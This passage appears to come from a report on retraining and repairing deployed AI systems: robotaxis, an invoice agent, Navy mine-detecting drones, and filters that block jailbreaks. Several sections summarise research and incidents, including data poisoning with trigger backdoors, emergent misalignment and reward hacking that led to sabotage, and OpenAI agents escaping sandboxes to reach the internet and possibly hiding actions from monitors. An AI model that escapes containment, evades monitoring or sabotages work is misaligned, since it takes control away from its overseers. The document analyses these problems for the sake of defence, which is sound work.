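Next, people label the data. Cordts and colleagues (2016) needed more than an hour and a half per image to precisely outline every object in the street images of *The Cityscapes Dataset*. At that rate, 2,000 images would take 50 people seven or eight working days. If the company needs only a box around each sign, and a box takes a minute, one person could finish in about four days. Some labels need an expert, such as the person Campbell describes who watches recorded radar and decides which signals are airliners, military aircraft or seagulls.

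The company also has to balance the new examples against the old ones. If it adds 500 pictures of temporary signs to a million others, the new pictures make up only 0.05% of the data and may have little effect. Showing each new picture to the model 100 times raises their share to about 5%. But the model may then memorise them, or start detecting temporary signs where there are none, because such signs are far more common in training than on the road.

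Training time depends on whether engineers start from scratch. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 language model took 30.84 million processor-hours to train, according to its model card. That is about 80 days on 16,000 processors. *Fine-tuning*, which continues training from the existing parameters, is much faster. *QLoRA* (Dettmers et al., 2023) reports fine-tuning a language model with 65 billion parameters in 24 hours on a single processor.

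Finally, engineers compare the new model with the old one and package it for the device. They often shrink it by storing each parameter less precisely. A model with a billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 0.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Over a link of one megabit per second, this reduces the transfer time from about four and a half hours to just over one. Rounding the parameters can change the model's decisions, so engineers should test the version that will run on the device as well as the one on their own computers.

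### Forgetting, overfitting and entanglement

A neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks. If engineers train it only on new examples, the training changes whichever parameters reduce errors on those examples, even if the old tasks depended on them. Researchers call the resulting loss of old abilities *catastrophic forgetting*. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 by training a small network on sums involving the number 1, then on sums involving 2. While learning the second set, the network quickly lost the ability to do the first.

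The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. This requires the old data, which a company may have deleted for privacy reasons or never had because it bought the model from somebody else. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a penalty on changing the parameters that matter most to old tasks:

training loss = loss on new data + (*λ* / 2) × Σ *F*ᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ\*)²

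Training adjusts the parameters to make this total as small as possible. Here *θ*ᵢ\* is the old value of a parameter, *θ*ᵢ is its new value, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it. Engineers choose *λ*, the strength of the penalty. If they set it too low, the model forgets the old tasks, and if they set it too high, it can't learn the correction.

*Overfitting* happens when a model learns details of its training examples instead of a rule that works elsewhere. The risk is especially high in a repair because there may be few incidents to learn from. If all 20 temporary signs the robotaxi missed stood next to yellow diggers, the retrained car may learn to stop for diggers. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding pictures of signs without diggers and diggers without signs.

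*Entanglement* means that a change to one input can alter how a model uses all the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues at Google, 2015) summarizes this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, the invoice agent may have learned to reject forgeries partly because the scanning software garbled their badly copied logos. If engineers install better scanning software that reads the logos cleanly, the agent may start paying the forgeries. Engineers therefore have to retest the agent after such a change, even though its own model is unchanged.

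### Poisoned and self-generated data

Attackers can tamper with a repair by planting misleading examples in the data, which is called *poisoning*. Incident data is an easy target because an attacker can cause incidents. If the company retrains its invoice agent on every payment a supplier disputes, a fraudster posing as a supplier can dispute hundreds of genuine payments.

Adding clean data may not dilute the effect of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden fault in language models of very different sizes, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The fault made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and a more harmful behaviour may be harder to plant.

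A company can also train its model on false labels that no attacker planted. If the agent paid 1,000 forged invoices and nobody noticed 800 of them, the records list those 800 as genuine. Training on the records teaches the agent to keep paying similar forgeries. Staff have to check a sample of its past decisions against outside evidence, such as calls to suppliers.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output gradually lose the rare cases in the original data. This matters for a safety repair because dangerous cases are often rare. Machine-written examples can still help if engineers keep the original data and have a reliable way to label the new examples.

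### When a narrow correction changes everything else

Training a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves in unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, for instance arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

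The flawed code alone didn't cause this. A model trained on a second set of examples, in which the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class, did not become harmful. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the examples matters. Training that rewards deceiving a user in one task may make a model more deceptive in general.

Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with different data in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and the effect appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters.

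The damage may be easy to repair once somebody notices it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour. But the repair was only partial in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). In that study, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and became harmful in other ways, including sabotage. Ordinary safety training on conversations then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

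Most repairs use examples of good behaviour, so they should be much less risky than these experiments. But an example can be good in one respect and bad in another. If engineers train the invoice agent to delay suspicious payments by giving suppliers made-up excuses, it will pay fewer forged invoices but might become less honest with its own company. After a narrow repair, engineers should test the model on tasks the repair was not meant to affect.

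### Fewer errors, but new ones

Even an improved model usually gets some cases wrong that the old one got right. Engineers call such a case a *regression*. Suppose the invoice agent makes 5,000 errors in 100,000 invoices. After retraining, it makes 4,000. The new version fixes 2,000 of the old errors and introduces 1,000:

5,000 − 2,000 + 1,000 = 4,000

The new version makes 20% fewer errors than the old one, but a quarter of its errors are on invoices that the old one handled correctly. It fails on about 1% of those 95,000 invoices.

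Those new errors can outweigh the improvement because people adapt to an AI's weaknesses. If staff know that the old agent did poorly on scanned invoices, they check those and catch 80% of its 5,000 errors, so 1,000 get through. The new version still makes 3,000 of the old errors, and staff miss 600 of them. If its 1,000 new errors are all on typed invoices, which nobody checks, the total that gets through rises to 1,600.

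Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. In their experiments, people who had learned when to trust an AI sometimes did worse after an update, even though the AI itself had become more accurate. The researchers proposed an extra penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right:

training loss = average error + *λ* × average error on cases the old version got right

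A higher *λ* produces fewer regressions but leaves more old errors in place. A cautious version of the invoice agent might fix only 900 errors and introduce 100. It would make 4,200 errors, 200 more than the first new version, but only 920 would get past staff. The cautious version is the better choice until staff learn to check typed invoices too.

Yan and colleagues (2021) developed a similar method for image recognition in *Positive-Congruent Training*. The method trains the new model to give answers close to the old model's, with more weight on the cases the old model got right. They reduced regressions further when the old model was an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers are combined. An ensemble takes more computing power to run, and a company that didn't use one before the failure can't benefit from this during the repair.

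These methods also need a record of the old model's answers, and somebody has to choose *λ*. They should protect some old answers more than others, because a regression in which the agent pays a fraudster matters much more than one in which it pays a supplier a day late. Engineers can therefore give dangerous errors more weight.

### The US Navy's six-day update

Some of the best evidence that organisations can retrain faster comes from the US Navy's underwater drones. Their models use sonar to find mines, and an unfamiliar type of mine or sea floor can make the models unreliable. Bloomberg quotes DIU officials saying that objects look different against sand, rock and debris, so a model trained in one ocean may need retraining for another.

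In 2022 the Navy and DIU hired five software companies for Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) to build tools for monitoring, retraining and redeploying these models. On 17 June 2024 DIU announced that the tools had cut the time for an update from six months to a few days (Verdict, 2024). ExecutiveBiz gives DIU's figure as a 97% reduction during an exercise in autumn 2023, which would leave about five and a half days.

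Handovers between people seem to have taken up much of the original six months. *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* (Taylor, 2024) reports that operators had to take the software out of the drone and mail it to engineers, who worked on it and sent it back. DIU's director, Doug Beck, said the new process takes one to two weeks, and took six days in an exercise with Australian forces. The Navy can now send a new model to a drone when it surfaces, without removing the drone from the water.

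Domino Data Lab, one of the five companies, claims a larger improvement. Its *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* reports that deployment time fell from six months to six days and retraining time from 12 months to six days. The company sells the software, and it doesn't explain whether the two six-day figures cover the same period.

Updating models is also easier in an exercise than in a war, because organisers who have laid practice mines know where they are and can label the data more easily. Eli Ford, a Navy commander, described staff collecting sonar data, training new models on it and sending them back to operators during the 2023 exercise. These accounts are evidence that the Navy can update its models quickly. They aren't evidence that the updates are good, because the accounts don't include how many mines the updated models found, how often they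 raised false alarms, or whether they still recognised the mines the old ones could find.

The Navy has nevertheless kept paying for the work. DIU's early contracts with the five companies had a ceiling of $7.5 million. Domino received a larger award the following year, covered in Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In April 2026 Domino won another contract, worth $16.6 million for the first year and up to $99.7 million if the Navy uses all four one-year extensions, according to the Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026). The notice mentions only machine learning, but *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) connects it to Project AMMO and the search for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

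Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week rather than a year. A Navy spokesman could not immediately comment. The estimate seems to assume that the Navy already has suitable recordings of Iranian mines. If it doesn't, someone has to find some of the mines first, and faster software won't shorten that search much.

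### Retraining a filter instead of the model

A company can sometimes respond faster by leaving its main model alone and retraining a smaller one that filters the main model's inputs. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried this against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. They adapted a filter after observing a few successful attacks, rather than trying to build one that stops every possible jailbreak.

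One study tested five defenses against six kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variations of an observed jailbreak. The most effective defense fine-tuned a filter on these variations, along with harmless prompts so that it would not learn to block everything. After one observed example of each kind, successful attacks fell by more than 99% for the same kinds of jailbreak and by about 94% for altered versions the filter had not seen.

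Without the variations, about 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used the full number. A method that used written text patterns did well on the original attacks but much worse on altered ones. The best filter refused slightly more harmless requests than before.

Peng and colleagues tested altered attacks prepared in advance, whereas real attackers could look for weaknesses in the new filter. The approach also depends on the company detecting the first attack and deploying the update quickly. It suits failures that each do little harm, such as a single scam email, but it is a poor defence if one answer could help somebody cause a disaster, because an attack has to succeed before the company can update the filter.

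Anthropic has since adopted Rapid Response in the safeguards for its more capable models, according to *Rapid Poison* (2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three universities. The researchers also found that attackers could exploit the method by poisoning the examples it learns from, for instance to make the filter block harmless requests. Because the method generates variations of its examples, it also multiplies the poisoned ones.

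*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that retrains when it receives unfamiliar kinds of prompts, with the aim of not forgetting what it learned earlier. After the last update, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 85% to 86% on familiar prompts. The filter needed more retraining for more complex attacks.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) points out that this filter retrains only when a prompt looks unusual, so a harmful prompt that resembles ordinary traffic may never trigger an update. The paper proposes learning continually from real traffic, with very little human confirmation. That would speed up the repair but leave fewer people to notice poisoned examples. A company could have a person review only the examples that will produce many variations, since an error in one of those does the most damage.

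Filters can regress too. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) warns that a new detector may suddenly block inputs the previous one allowed and disrupt customers' work. It recommends deploying basic protection quickly, then using the collected attacks to train a stronger detector.

### Choosing a repair

*Model editing*, another alternative to retraining, directly changes selected parameters to alter a particular fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they reworded the question. Editing suits a fact that has changed, such as the name of a company's director. It is much less suitable for a habit like flattery, which depends on many parameters and appears in many different situations.

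Editing one fact can also leave related facts inconsistent with it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) found that editing methods often failed to change facts that followed from the edited one. Repeated edits can cause the same forgetting as retraining.

| Repair | Typical speed | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Weeks or months for a large model | Anything the model learns | Regressions in any task |
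| Fine-tuning | Hours or days once the data is ready | A skill or habit | Forgetting, overfitting, changes in unrelated behaviour |
| Model editing | Minutes for a few facts | Particular facts | Inconsistent facts, damage after many edits |
| External filter | Hours for a simple rule, days or weeks for a new learned filter | Only what goes into or comes out of the model | Blocked harmless requests, missed new attacks |

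These speeds do not include diagnosis or most testing. A small model may take only hours to retrain fully, which also makes it practical to start again from corrected data.

A company might combine several repairs, adding a filter on the first day, fine-tuning the model over the following weeks, and correcting the original data before it next trains a model from scratch. It should decide whether to remove the filter separately from fine-tuning, because the model may still have the fault in cases the fine-tuning didn't cover. If the company doesn't correct the original data, its next model may learn the same fault from it.

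Better tools can remove the delays caused by mailing software, waiting for a computer, converting files or comparing versions by hand. They help less when engineers need examples of something rare, or when experts disagree about the right label. If engineers wait 60 days for examples during a 90-day repair, the repair will still take 63 days even if everything else becomes ten times faster. The robotaxi company could save more time by putting up temporary signs on a test track and driving past them to collect examples.

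## Testing the repair and lifting the restriction

Once the robotaxi company has retrained its model on temporary stop signs, it has to check whether the new version stops at them and still does everything else. The throttle protects the public in the meantime, but it keeps the new version out of the situations where it most needs testing.

### From a replay to a full release

Engineers usually begin with cheap tests that can't hurt anyone, starting with a replay of the original incident. If the new version still drives past the sign, the repair has failed. If it stops, they have learned only that it can handle that one sign, and perhaps not even that if the recording was in the training data.

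Next, the testers vary the incident by lowering the sign, tilting it, dimming the light and removing the digger beside it. They also include cases where the car should keep going, such as a red octagon in an advertisement, because a car that brakes for anything red would pass the first test. These tests can still miss failures that depend on something nobody thought to vary.

The engineers then test old capabilities, comparing the two versions case by case so that a better average doesn't hide regressions. They can't detect damage to an ability they have no test for. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's evaluations because none of them measured flattery.

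A simulator can run the new version through thousands of building sites overnight without injuring anyone. But if the simulator's designers left out builders who wave cars past the sign, the results don't show how the car responds to them.

In *shadow mode*, the new version runs on live inputs and engineers record its decisions, while a person or the old version stays in control. This exposes the new version to real dust, glare and builders. Like a replayed drive, though, it can't show how other road users would have responded to the new version's decisions. Shadow mode works better for the invoice agent, because paying one invoice rarely affects the next.

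In a *staged release*, the company first lets the new version drive a small share of the fleet, perhaps 1% of the cars, and expands the release only if that version performs well. A small stage will probably miss rare faults and faults that appear only when many cars act at once, such as a flood of requests to remote operators. A stage can also end before faults become apparent. If suppliers take 30 days to complain about a missing payment, a first week without complaints is little evidence that the invoice agent is paying the right people.

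After the full release, the company keeps monitoring the cars and has a rollback ready. But rolling back restores the dangerous fault, so the company has to reimpose the throttle at the same time. Monitoring misses failures that nobody records, such as a car running a stop sign on an empty street.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails at each temporary stop sign with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* signs without failing is

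(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*⁻ⁿᵖ

If the repaired system fails with probability *p* in each encounter, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent encounters falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* encounters without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 / *n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

To support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 failure-free encounters with temporary stop signs. That takes 15 days if its cars encounter 2,000 of these signs a day, or 150 days if the throttle cuts encounters to 10% of normal.

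The company needs even more encounters if it allows for some failures:

| Failures | Encounters needed | Days at 2,000 a day | Days at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 15 | 150 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 24 | 237 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 32 | 315 |

The company should choose a row before the test begins. If it starts with the first row and moves down each time a car fails, it gives a bad repair several chances to pass, and the 95% no longer holds. If engineers change the software after a failure, they have to start counting again.

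Even a good repair can fail this test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, three times better than required, the cars have only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

Showing that a repair has helped takes much less evidence. If the old version failed at 1 sign in 500, 1,500 encounters without a failure are enough to conclude that the new one is better, though it could still fail at 1 sign in 600. The company would have those encounters within a day at the normal rate, or in about eight days under the throttle.

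The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble those the cars will have later. If the cars pass the same building site 30,000 times, the company learns little about other sites.

Regulators sometimes require far less driving than the rule of three would. The California DMV requires most manufacturers to test driverless cars for at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads before applying to deploy them. A company that drives that far without an injury crash can claim only a rate below 60 per million miles, which is 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. To show that its cars match the benchmark, it would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. The company may still discover conditions its cars can't handle, because it must spread the 50,000 miles throughout the intended operational design domain.

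### Collecting evidence under a throttle

A throttle can stay in place because it keeps the company from collecting the evidence needed to lift it. Running the new version in shadow mode can help. Suppose the company does this in 100 cars with human drivers, sends them to areas with many building sites, and each car passes 15 temporary stop signs a day. That adds 1,500 encounters a day to the 200 a day the throttle allows, so the company reaches 30,000 in 18 days instead of 150.

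The shorter test also assumes that the cameras get the same view of the sign as they would if the AI were driving. Human drivers may slow down early, which would give the cameras a longer and clearer view. The test further assumes that someone can correctly judge who was right when the AI and the driver disagree, and that a correct decision in shadow mode would have led to a safe stop.

A simulator can produce a million encounters in a night, but the new version could pass all of them and still fail too often on the road. Suppose the simulator realistically represents only 95% of real encounters. If the car fails 1 time in 100 in the other 5%, its overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit.

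To support an overall rate of 1 in 10,000, the company has to show that the car fails less than 1 time in 500 in that other 5%, which requires 1,500 real encounters of that kind. Its unrestricted cars would meet only 100 of these a day, so it would still need 15 days. Simulation therefore saves time only if the company can seek out the situations the simulator omits. If test drivers can find 300 a day, the company needs five days.

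Engineers can also check the simulator by running the old version in it. If the old version fails at 1 sign in 500 on real roads but never in the simulator, they shouldn't trust its results for the new version.

Finally, the company can lift the throttle in steps:

| Share of normal encounters | Days | Failure-free encounters so far | Failure rate supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
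| 25% | 14 | 10,000 | Below 1 in 3,333 |
| 50% | 20 | 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |

This takes 49 days instead of 150, but the company lets more cars drive before it has ruled out a failure rate above its limit. It can keep the danger small by going back to the previous step at the first failure.

### Waymo's return to freeways

Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 but kept driving on other roads. It said its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, Waymo could collect 30,000 encounters in three days. But how a car handles a closed lane on a city street is poor evidence of how it will handle one on a freeway, where cars travel faster and the layout is different. If 1 in 20 of those encounters had been on freeways, Waymo would have needed 60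 days of normal service to collect 30,000 freeway encounters, and during the pause it had no normal freeway service from which to collect them.

On 1 June, Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones, and a week later it decided on a recall. In the version of the recall report that NHTSA dates 17 June, Waymo promises only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated the same day, describes the remedy as still under development, although Waymo had begun installing it on 16 June.

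The 2 July version, also on file with NHTSA, is much more specific. To address the two faults Waymo had identified, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards. The cars also slow down when they detect that they may be in one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Outside the driving software, Waymo improved how it identifies planned construction zones and keeps cars out of them, and made more remote assistance available to cars that enter one.

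Slowing down and calling for help are useful because they don't require the first two changes to work every time. A car that mistakenly enters a construction zone at 25 mph is much less dangerous to workers than one that enters at 65.

Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, nine days after it started installing the software and four days before it had updated the last car. Starting before the whole fleet was updated is safe as long as only updated cars go back. The report contains no test results and no failure rate that the cars had to stay below. Waymo presumably relied on simulation and test drives, since nine days of ordinary driving could not have provided enough evidence.

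Waymo restricted its freeway driving twice in the spring, and both times it tied the end of the restriction to completing work rather than to results. The May condition, which required Waymo to address the root causes, was stricter than the April one, but it still depended on Waymo identifying all of those causes. Three more cars drove into closed lanes in November, so the June repair evidently did not cover every case.

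A measurable condition for lifting the restriction might have been that cars with a trained driver on board handle a set number of freeway closures correctly. A similar condition would have been useful for Waymo's school-bus repair, which NHTSA is still questioning a year later.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI restored access to one of its models more gradually. It had trained the model to work on difficult problems for long periods and was letting a limited number of staff use it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that access was paused after the model failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not detected. A model that works for hours has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and tests designed for shorter tasks may miss those actions.

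OpenAI used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's behaviour over long tasks. It also added monitoring of trajectories (the whole sequence of an agent's actions) and let users see and control more of what the model was doing. It then restored limited access.

Monitoring an agent's sequence of actions can reveal a danger that no single action does. An agent might list the files in a folder, copy one, rename it and upload it to a website. Each step is ordinary, but together they may amount to stealing data. The monitor may miss the pattern, or detect it only after the upload.

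OpenAI based the new evaluations on failures it had already seen, so they are best at detecting similar ones. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, and concludes that developers also need close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back a model. Limiting access means that fewer people are affected while developers look for failures the evaluations missed.

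### Resuming training after a pause

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each research project. Some projects resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

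The requirements included stronger sandboxes for model-written code, and network controls designed to stop one compromised program from reaching the internet by itself. OpenAI also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its most capable models used tools. It estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

Projects involving Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, had to meet the strictest standard, and many were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which makes sense because that research could help show whether the other projects were safe to resume. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale.

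Despite these precautions, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. OpenAI had said in August that it had only started implementing some of its new requirements, so the controls may not have been applied to the system with the error.

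OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending its September pause after 11 days, and disclosed this on 23 October. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched software, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

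This was a much better test than replaying the September escape, because the agents could look for routes nobody had thought of. OpenAI drew a fairly narrow conclusion, that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are difficult to use or visible to the monitors may still exist, and for the visible ones, the monitors would have to alert staff in time.

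The rule of three applies to escapes too. If agents make 300 escape attempts after the fixes and all of them fail, the chance of success could still be as high as 1 in 100 per attempt. At that rate, a training run with 10,000 similar attempts could produce 100 escapes. A later model may also be better at escaping than the agents used in the test.

One flaw the agents found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. People using the released version therefore still had the flaw months later.

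Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's work. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the organisations had not verified this.

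### Approving changes in advance

A regulator may have to review a tested repair before it can be released. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a significant change to a device usually requires a new submission. For the most common kind of submission, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer its questions.

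Since December 2022, US law has allowed companies to avoid some of these submissions with a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it approves both, the company may later make the changes in the plan without asking again. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI in medical devices recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of each planned change
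- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing it, including the results a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks

Suppose a company's software warns nurses about sepsis, and its plan covers retraining for new blood-testing machines. Under the plan, the company must test each new version on 2,000 patients whose records were not used in training. It may release a version only if that version detects at least 85% of sepsis cases and raises no more false alarms than before. When a hospital installs a new machine and the software starts missing cases, the company retrains and tests the software in two weeks. Without the plan, the hospital might have to wait another three months for the FDA's decision.

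The plan saves time because the FDA has reviewed the method before anything goes wrong. It doesn't shorten the diagnosis, data collection or tests, and it doesn't help if the new version fails those tests or if the plan doesn't cover that kind of repair. Companies can't easily avoid this last limit by writing a very broad plan, because the FDA expects the changes to be specific and testable. Repairs for faults that nobody foresaw are therefore the least likely to qualify for a quick update.

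A company also can't use a plan to give a device a new purpose. If it wants the software to prescribe antibiotics as well as warn nurses, it needs a new submission. If it changes a device to reduce a risk to health, it may have to report the correction to the FDA even when the plan allows the change.

A company can satisfy such a plan by luck if it keeps using the same test. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing. If the company tries 20 such versions and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new patients for the final test.

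Robotaxi companies don't need a plan like this to update their cars, because NHTSA does not approve driving software before companies install it. But if Waymo had agreed in advance which tests its cars had to pass before returning to freeways, outsiders could have checked whether they passed.

### Lifting the throttle, keeping it or making it permanent

An operator should lift a throttle when the repaired AI is likely to do less harm than whatever has replaced it. In the earlier example, the robotaxi AI causes 1 serious injury per million trips in rain if the repair has worked and 21 if it hasn't, while human drivers cause 5. Let *q* be the probability that the repair has worked. Lifting the throttle reduces expected injuries if

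*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 21 < 5

This holds when *q* is above 80%. The company can reach that confidence with a good diagnosis, simulation and shadow mode, well before its cars have driven the 600,000 rainy trips that the rule of three requires. The cars can't drive any of those trips themselves under the throttle, because people drive every trip in rain.

The 80% is an average over everyone on the road. The company might reasonably demand more certainty if the remaining danger falls mainly on children, or if one failure could injure hundreds of people. It also has a financial reason to overestimate *q*, so someone who isn't responsible for the release schedule should estimate it.

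Before lifting the throttle, the operator should be able to confirm that:

- the new version has passed tests whose pass marks the operator set beforehand
- the tests cover every known kind of failure, including any that the diagnosis doesn't explain
- every copy returning to the restricted work runs the new version
- staff can reimpose the throttle within minutes, including at night

If one of these is missing, the operator should keep the throttle and write down what evidence it needs, who will collect it and when they will review the decision. It can still lift the restriction in one area while keeping it in another. For example, the robotaxi company might allow its cars back into light rain before heavy rain.

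A permanent restriction makes sense when a repair costs more than the restricted work is worth. Suppose repairing the AI's driving in rain and testing the repair would cost $2 million, and the throttle costs the company $200,000 a week in lost earnings. The repair would pay for itself in ten weeks. If the fault appeared only in hailstorms and affected 100 trips a week, the throttle would cost $2,000 a week and the repair would take 19 years to pay for itself. In that case, the company should remove hailstorms from the cars' operational design domain and arrange other transport for those riders.

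Some restrictions are worth keeping even after a successful repair. OpenAI resumed training in October with internet access blocked, so a model that still tried to get out would have to break through another barrier. The robotaxi company could likewise keep its cars at low speed near building sites after they had learned to recognise temporary stop signs. That might add a minute to a trip, but a car that missed a sign would have more time to brake for people behind the sign.
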